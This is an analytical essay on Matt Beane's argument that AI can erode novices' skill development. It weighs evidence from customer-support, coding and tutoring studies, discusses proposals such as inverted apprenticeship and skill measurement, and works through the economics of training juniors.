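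Junior developers describe a similar change in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026). In 12 of 13 accounts, they had stopped asking seniors how to implement something or which library to use. They still asked about project conventions, business rules and the system's design. Those questions involve more complexity in Beane's sense, so the remaining conversations may be more valuable. However, small questions also let a novice show effort and an expert notice confusion, and juniors who have never asked them may find it harder to ask bigger ones.

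The evidence on complexity is mixed. One Anthropic employee explained that people who debug by hand learn how the system works by reading documents and code that don't directly solve the problem. Claude skips that reading and goes straight to the problem. Yet other employees were working well outside their specialities, and in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), 36.9% of 331 Microsoft developers described doing work that had been beyond their reach. AI can evidently widen the range of work people do, but this counts as complexity in Beane's sense only if they also come to understand that work.

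### When AI helps novices most

The strongest evidence against a general claim that AI harms novices comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 support agents at a software company as it gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the less experienced and less skilled agents resolved about 30% more. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it.

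Some of that could have been copying. To test for learning, the researchers looked at periods when the assistant was down. Agents still did better than before they had it, especially if they had used it for longer and followed its suggestions more closely. This is better evidence of lasting skill than a quiz taken minutes after a task. But it comes from one company, and the agents who followed the suggestions most closely may also have been the most eager to learn.

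The result is hard to square with Beane's inclusion of call centres on his list, but it fits his mechanism better than it seems to. The company gave the tool to novices as well as experts, and agents already worked individually, so there was no shared task for an expert to take back. The developers had also trained the model to favour the conversations of top performers, so it passed some of their expertise on to novices. Agents still had plenty to work out for themselves, because they followed only 38% of the suggestions on average and the system offered none when it had too little relevant data.

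*Verified, not generated* (2026) offers a similar explanation for why studies disagree. AI helps weaker workers when it carries expertise they lack or when its output is reliably good. It does harm when users must judge doubtful advice, or when students can get answers without working through the problems. The benefits vary even in customer support. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment at Alibaba in which AI improved agents' interactions with customers but not the rate at which they resolved problems, and disrupted the work of top performers.

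In the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the best agents followed more of the tool's suggestions over time, even though the quality of their conversations fell slightly. If top performers stop devising their own solutions, future models will have less expertise to learn from, even if the tool helps novices now.

In the summary of *The Specter of Skills Inequality* (2024), Beane writes that AI speeds up learning, but only for people who have resources such as talent, networks, training and time. He expects AI to widen the gap between workers, whereas the support assistant narrowed it. The difference could be due to the tools, since the company had built its best agents' experience into the assistant, while a person using a general chatbot has to know what to ask.

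### Skill as growth in productivity

In July 2026 Beane restated his argument in terms managers would recognise. He told Korte that he used to treat skill development as separate from productivity, but now sees it as "the change in your productivity over time". He then described a bet in which a firm's productivity rises to 1.4 times its present level, but its ceiling is then fixed or slowly falls. He thinks most leaders would refuse the bet if someone put it to them that way, but that many are accepting it.

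This example uses invented growth rates to illustrate the bet. Firm A uses AI to jump to 1.4 and stays there. Firm B keeps its novices involved, starts at 1.0 and grows 10% a year. B catches up when 1.1^t = 1.4, so t = ln 1.4 / ln 1.1, or about 3.5 years. If A instead declines by 2% a year, B catches up after about 2.9 years.

But B has produced less in the meantime, and its total output doesn't catch up with A's for about 6.7 years. Many of the people it trained may have left by then, which is Becker's problem again. This estimate also assumes that A's productivity stays constant. If better AI raises it by 5% a year, B needs about 7.2 years to catch up, and at 10% a year B never catches up.

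The example also shows a weakness in Beane's new definition. A worker's output can grow because she has improved or because her employer has bought a better tool, and only the first is skill development. To tell which happened, an employer would have to see what she can do without the tool, or compare people using the same tool.

### Whether people will still need the skill

Some of the engineers Anthropic interviewed aren't worried about getting rusty. One said the fear assumes that coding will go back to how it was before AI. Programmers once managed a computer's memory by hand, and most have since lost any deep understanding of it without obvious harm to their careers. Goedecke adds that companies pay engineers to deliver working software, whether or not they learn from it.

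Improvements in AI have strengthened this objection. Between February and August 2025, the average length of Claude Code's longest run of actions without human input in a session rose from about 10 to 21, and design and planning grew from 1% to 10% of its use at Anthropic. As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Beane told Korte that people should develop their taste and get better at choosing problems and designing systems, which he thinks AI can carry out "but not originate". The growth in design work suggests that this limit is already shifting, so it is a risky basis for deciding what to teach someone starting a career.

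Whether Firm B's training pays off depends on how much human skill adds once AI is good. Suppose both firms can buy the same improving AI. If skilled people multiply what the AI produces, B gains from both the AI and its people, and still overtakes A after 3.5 years. If skill no longer adds anything, B has paid for training it didn't need.

The best reason to think human skill will remain useful is that people have to notice when AI is wrong. An Anthropic security engineer recalled Claude proposing a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", which an inexperienced person might have accepted. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, AI users fell furthest behind on debugging, the skill they would need to catch such mistakes. Models may get better at checking their own work, and supervising them may take fewer experts than doing the work by hand. Still, overestimating AI is harder for a firm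 to correct than underestimating it, because the firm can buy more AI next month but can't quickly replace ten years of missing experience.

Beane concedes on Awesome at Your Job that it is sometimes right to sacrifice human skill for "a giant productivity gain". He sets no threshold, but the trade looks safest when AI does a task reliably and people can judge the result without knowing how to do the task themselves. Making charts, a skill one Anthropic engineer didn't mind losing, may be such a task. Debugging is much less suitable, because checking whether the AI has found the real fault takes much of the skill needed to find it.

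## Beane's proposals for work and tools that build skill

Beane's main example of a robot that improved learning comes from military bomb disposal. *How can we preserve human ability in the age of machines?*, an excerpt from his book, introduces an expert he calls Ernie. Before robots arrived, Ernie walked up to the bomb in a 75-pound protective suit while the novice waited in a bombproof truck a hundred metres away. Ernie reported over a headset, but protocol kept his reports short, and he couldn't convey much of what he saw or how he was making decisions. Reviews afterwards helped a little. Ernie recalled that his own time as a novice had felt like breathing through a straw.

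The PackBot, a 40-pound robot with one arm, entered service in the early 2000s. Some experimentation led to a new arrangement in which Ernie sits in the truck beside his trainee, Deshaun, who steers the robot with a controller much like a PlayStation's. Ernie tracks the surroundings and the tactics, and asks Deshaun questions so that Deshaun learns to do the same.

Deshaun gets challenge because he does the difficult part himself, with help close by. He gets complexity because Ernie's questions make him think about the whole scene as well as the robot's arm. The two also talk throughout the job, which they could hardly do before, and this gives them a chance to build the trust that connection requires.

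Beane gives more credit to the decision about who holds the controls than to the robot's design. Ernie could easily have kept the controller and left Deshaun to watch, as surgical residents do. Evidence from surgery supports Beane's view, because residents at the sites he studied operated very little even though the surgical robot's second console made it easy to hand over control.

But the nature of the job may explain more than Beane allows. Novices in bomb disposal had almost no shared work before the robot, so they had little to lose when it arrived. The robot also keeps both men out of danger, so a trainee's mistake is more likely to destroy a machine than to kill someone. Handing over the controls is much harder for a surgeon, because it puts a patient at risk. Beane gives no figures on how well trainees like Deshaun later perform, and he grants that seniors may sometimes take the controls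 too often.

### Discover, develop and deploy

Beane's procedure for moving a workplace towards an arrangement like Deshaun's has three parts: discover, develop and deploy. According to Admired Leadership, discovery means finding out where and why challenge, complexity and connection are under threat in a workplace. The book's checklists can help, as can looking for a place where people are learning well, such as another department, and asking what could transfer.

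Developing means designing roles and technology that serve both output and skill. For example, Beane suggests giving formal roles to people whom a new technology has turned into experts, in fields as different as midwifery and firefighting. In deployment, managers decide who takes part in the new way of working and how to set up the tools. Beane says that at this stage "you have to take a stand for skill".

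A law firm that uses AI to review documents could apply the procedure. It might find that juniors no longer hear partners discuss a case, except on one team where a partner and a junior go through the doubtful documents together. It could make this a regular session for every team. When it deploys the next version of the software, it could send doubtful documents to the pair instead of to the partner alone.

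Discovering shadow learners' methods may be the hardest part. They have often found the best ones, but Beane notes that employers could shame or fire them for it, so they have good reason to keep quiet. A researcher who promises confidentiality will probably hear more from them than their manager does.

### Seniors who learn from juniors

Sometimes senior people need to learn, too. *Inverted Apprenticeship* (Beane and Anthony, 2024) compares fieldwork on urological surgeons and investment bankers facing new technologies. Other people take seniors' rank as a sign of expertise, so seniors feel pressure not to take comprehensive training, or even to be seen taking it. They are also busy solving complex problems with the old methods. In an inverted apprenticeship, a senior rearranges the work with juniors to practice with the technology without losing rank.

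Beane and Anthony identified four pathways, which they called seeking, stalling, leveraging and confronting. All four let seniors keep or improve their position, but how well seniors learned the technology varied widely, and most of the pathways undermined the juniors' learning.

Only seeking benefits both sides, according to Admired Leadership. Its example is Darren, a senior banker who pulled promising juniors away from their usual work to struggle with a new technology alongside him. This helped the juniors because Darren freed their time and shared the struggle. In less fair arrangements, Beane says, the junior has to "pay double", presumably by teaching the senior while still having to earn a chance to learn the job. But even seeking may leave out juniors who don't already look promising.

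Beane thinks AI creates more opportunities for a fair exchange between senior and junior workers. Senior software developers already learn from juniors how to use AI, and can offer them access to harder problems in return. Employers who ask for "AI-native" juniors are setting up this exchange, whether or not they realise it.

Kellogg and colleagues doubt that juniors can teach generative AI reliably. According to MIT Sloan's *The risk of letting junior professionals teach AI to senior colleagues*, they interviewed 78 junior consultants in July and August 2023, after the consultants had used GPT-4 on a business problem for a fictional clothing retailer. The researchers asked what difficulties AI might cause between the juniors and their managers, and how to deal with those difficulties.

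The juniors' answers showed a shallow understanding of the technology and focused on changing people's routines within a single project, whereas experts would change the system or make demands of its developers. For example, juniors proposed training people to check AI's answers, but experts would be more inclined to use a model that links to its sources.

MIT Sloan's *No shortcuts for Generative AI Upskilling* (2024) presents this as a departure from Beane's research, which had not considered the risks specific to generative AI. The finding weakens any plan that relies on juniors to know best, but it is less damaging to seeking, where the senior takes part and can supply judgement the junior lacks. The consultants also had little experience with the technology, and the researchers asked them to imagine problems instead of watching them teach anyone. Kellogg draws a moderate conclusion in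 SHRM's *Why Younger Workers Teaching Generative AI Can Be Risky*, where she calls the paper a "cautionary tale" for leaders who might rely only on juniors.

### Impossible tasks

A newer idea comes from interviews that Beane and five doctoral students conducted about AI in software development. In *Matt Beane on the 3 Cs of skill development*, he says the study covered more than 80 organisations and that several used the same practice. A senior engineer gathers four or five juniors and gives each an impossible task, such as doing three weeks of work in two or eight hours, which they can only attempt by using AI as aggressively as possible. Everyone expects the code to have subtle flaws. The senior then sits down with each junior, points out three or four problem areas, and often leaves the junior to work out what is wrong and fix it.

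This moves the challenge from writing code to diagnosing it. In Anthropic's trial, the people who had AI fix their errors scored lowest, so it makes sense to leave the fixing to the junior. However, a junior could paste the senior's comments back into the AI, so the senior would probably have to ask the junior to explain each fault in person.

Beane says about 80% of the code is fit for use and arrives 90% faster than it otherwise would. These figures look like illustrations rather than measurements. If five juniors each produce three weeks' worth of code and a fifth of it is flawed, the senior has to review 15 weeks' worth of code and guide repairs to three weeks' worth. A busy senior may well let AI do the repairs, which would make the novices optional again.

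The study was unpublished in July 2025, when Beane expected to submit it that autumn at the earliest and publish it about two years later. It still appeared to be unpublished in late 2026. He called the sample "globally representative" and thought the pattern was promising because firms seemed to have invented it independently. But Beane (2025) says in *How Engineers Actually Use GenAI* that he reached participants through Gene Kim's professional community, where 83 organisations signed up. Firms in one community attend the same conferences and read the same authors, so they may have picked up the idea from each other. They are also probably keener on new methods than most firms.

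### Paying managers to involve juniors

Seniors need a reason to spend time helping juniors build skill. Beane told Korte that managers should "take a hit" on their bonus if they don't create work that supports both the expert and the junior while getting the job done, even if the work is sometimes slower. He compares this to a teaching hospital, which could hire another surgeon but accepts a small delay to bring a resident up to speed.

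The comparison is awkward because his surgery study took place in teaching hospitals, and most residents there barely operated. A hospital's teaching mission evidently doesn't determine what a surgeon does at the console. A bonus might work better because it affects the person who makes the decision. But if the employer counts interactions instead of learning, managers can earn the bonus by holding meetings where nobody learns anything.

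### Chatbots that build skill

Beane has a financial interest in his proposals for tools. He is chief executive of SkillBench, which he co-founded with the computer scientist Juho Kim. SkillBench sells companies a way to measure how AI affects their workers' skill as well as their output.

Beane's simplest proposal is a free set of custom instructions for ChatGPT, two short paragraphs that he condensed from his book and posted online. They are meant to make the chatbot leave some of the work to him, bring up related matters, and prompt him to connect with other people. When he requested code to predict when rocket boosters would land near Santa Barbara, the reply included a question about whether he could connect with anyone local about it, and he found a club of rocket enthusiasts.

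On the podcast Awesome at Your Job, Beane says he dismisses these suggestions about 90% of the time. The other 10% could still be worth the irritation. But a junior worker with a deadline has less freedom to follow them than a professor like Beane, and one person's experience is weak evidence.

He agrees that users shouldn't have to fix the problem themselves, and compares expecting that of them to asking smokers to install their own filters. He wants AI companies to turn such suggestions on by default, perhaps with a slider that lets users set how much annoyance they will accept. The podcast's host pointed out that people readily accept the default contribution to a retirement plan. Unlike that default, however, a suggestion to try a harder version of a task requires effort each time a user accepts it.

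Beane advises corporate buyers to put pressure on AI companies by giving vendors two extra weeks to revise their proposals. Each vendor would have to give reasonable assurance that employees will build more skill with its product than with a competitor's, while still becoming more productive. Vendors would need evidence of skill to do this, so the advice would also create demand for the kind of measurement that SkillBench sells.

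In July 2025, Beane said no major provider had set up its chatbot so that people became more skilled just by using it. AI companies now offer optional learning modes. OpenAI's study mode and Google's Guided Learning, both introduced in mid-2025, respond with questions and hints and check the user's understanding. Anthropic has a similar mode, and its version for Claude Code leaves small pieces of a program for the user to write. These modes partly address Beane's criticism, but users have to choose them and can switch back to ordinary answers when they get impatient.

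### Whether guarded tools help people learn

The best test of this kind of design took place in a Turkish high school. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, randomly assigned classes totalling nearly a thousand students to practise maths in one of three ways. One group had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4. Another had a tutor, based on the same model, that gave hints but was instructed not to reveal answers. The third had only textbooks and notes. All the students then took an exam without help.

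These are the average scores out of 100, with the researchers' estimated effects added to the textbook group's average:

| Group | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guarded tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. The guarded tutor raised practice scores by 127%, and its users' exam scores did not differ significantly from those of the textbook group.

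*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, concludes that students did worse mainly because they used the plain chatbot as a crutch. Their most common message to it was "What is the answer?" The chatbot got the practice problems right only about half the time, but its mistakes don't seem to have been the main cause. Students with the plain chatbot didn't realise they had learned less, and those with the guarded tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they had.

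In one of Beane's examples, he had undergraduates with little or no coding experience use AI to analyse a giant dataset in Python and publish their code. They all succeeded and, he told MIT Sloan, "felt incredibly capable". They may well have learned a lot, but neither the finished code nor the feeling shows what they could do afterwards without AI.

Bastani and colleagues' results support Beane's view that design matters, since both chatbots used the same model. But the guarded tutor only avoided the harm, whereas Beane wants tools that leave people more skilled. The tutor also relied on solutions and lists of common mistakes that teachers had written for each problem, which a chatbot helping with a new problem at work wouldn't have.

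Other AI tutors have produced better results. KQED describes a randomised trial at Harvard in which physics students learned more than twice as much from an AI tutor in their dorms as in their usual class, and in less time. The tests came straight after each lesson, so they don't show how long the learning lasted.

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* reports a randomised trial with more than 6,000 middle-school students, in which those with AI support attempted fewer questions but answered them more accurately. The Turkish results show that accuracy with help doesn't guarantee learning. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a 2026 study of disadvantaged students, suggests that an AI mentor that refuses to give answers can help students manage their own learning.

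These trials make it plausible that the companies' learning modes help, but the trials tested tutors built for education, with students whose main task was to learn. They don't show that a learning mode makes employees more skilled, and they can't show whether a chatbot's suggestion to consult a colleague leads to a useful relationship.

### Matching people to projects

Beane would also use AI to find opportunities for novices. A worker's software agent would read her emails, calendar and documents to identify the skills she wants to improve. It would exchange information with the agents of project managers across the company and propose a match. In his example from chip design, a junior engineer in upstate New York needs practice with power optimisation, and a senior engineer in Jakarta could use help with a custom chip for a week or two. No human manager would know about both. Beane said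 in July 2025 that he had not yet seen anyone implement the full version.

Such a system would do more to find work for juniors than to get seniors to accept them. The engineer in Jakarta may still prefer to do the job alone with better software. Workers may also object to an employer's system that tracks where they struggle. Beane suggests that agents could use the same information to prepare performance reviews, which might discourage people from struggling where the system can record it.

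### Measuring skill alongside output

Beane argues that companies can't manage the trade-off between productivity and skill because they measure only productivity. SkillBench's pilot at CommBank, an Australian bank, shows how he hopes to change this. SkillBench's software records developers' conversations with AI and the changes they make to their code, then works out who contributed what. It also sends developers nudges so Beane can test how their use of AI affects results such as code quality.

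When Beane presented the pilot in 2025, he had two weeks of data from nine developers and acknowledged that the results were preliminary. He said AI had contributed ten times as much as the humans, but his character counts (25.1 million for AI and 3.4 million for humans) put the ratio at about seven. Some developers let AI write the code and made small changes, others used it to discuss ideas and heavily reworked its code, and some didn't use it at all.

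These patterns could be useful to an employer, but they describe how people work, not how skilled they are. A developer may leave an AI's code unchanged because she can't judge it, or because she has judged it correctly. To tell the difference, SkillBench would have to connect the patterns to what developers can do later, preferably without AI.

In July 2026 Beane told Korte that he had not met a firm trying to automate the learning process itself, although he spoke with leaders at four to six organisations a week. He said the best of them were running experiments and trying hard to hire juniors, but were doing all of this manually. This suggests that his more ambitious proposals remained largely untried two years after the book came out. However, Beane sells a product meant to fill this gap, and the leaders who talk to him aren't a random sample.

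### Who pays when a trained junior can leave

A firm that follows Beane's advice still faces Becker's problem that the people it trains may leave for competitors. Suppose training a junior costs the firm $20,000 of a senior's time, and she then earns the firm $10,000 a year more than it pays her. If she has a 20% chance of leaving at the end of each year, she will stay for five years on average, and the firm will get back $50,000. If the chance is 60%, she will stay for 20 months on average, and the firm will get back less than $17,000, which doesn't cover the cost of training her.

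Beane answers that training helps firms keep people. He told Dawson that talented workers will figure out which employers make them more skilled and "vote with their feet". He also expects firms that neglect training to pay for remedial training later. He guaranteed that firms that just hand out AI licences will lose to their competitors, but then added "a big asterisk", because having fewer juniors will sometimes be the right choice.

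The retention argument is reasonable for firms with a reputation for training, at least while their juniors still have more to learn there. But better measurement of skill could make retention harder, because a junior who can prove to her employer how much she has learned may be able to prove it to a rival too.

Others can share the cost of training. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, helps pay teaching hospitals to train residents, so the deal Beane wants other organisations to copy depends partly on public money. Juniors can also contribute by accepting lower pay, though those without savings may not be able to afford it.

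Training is easiest to fund when it also gives the senior something useful right away. In inverted apprenticeship, the senior learns a new tool, and impossible tasks produce usable code. Both benefits may shrink, though. A senior needs a limited number of lessons, and once AI can produce clean code without a junior, the firm has to pay for the training separately again.
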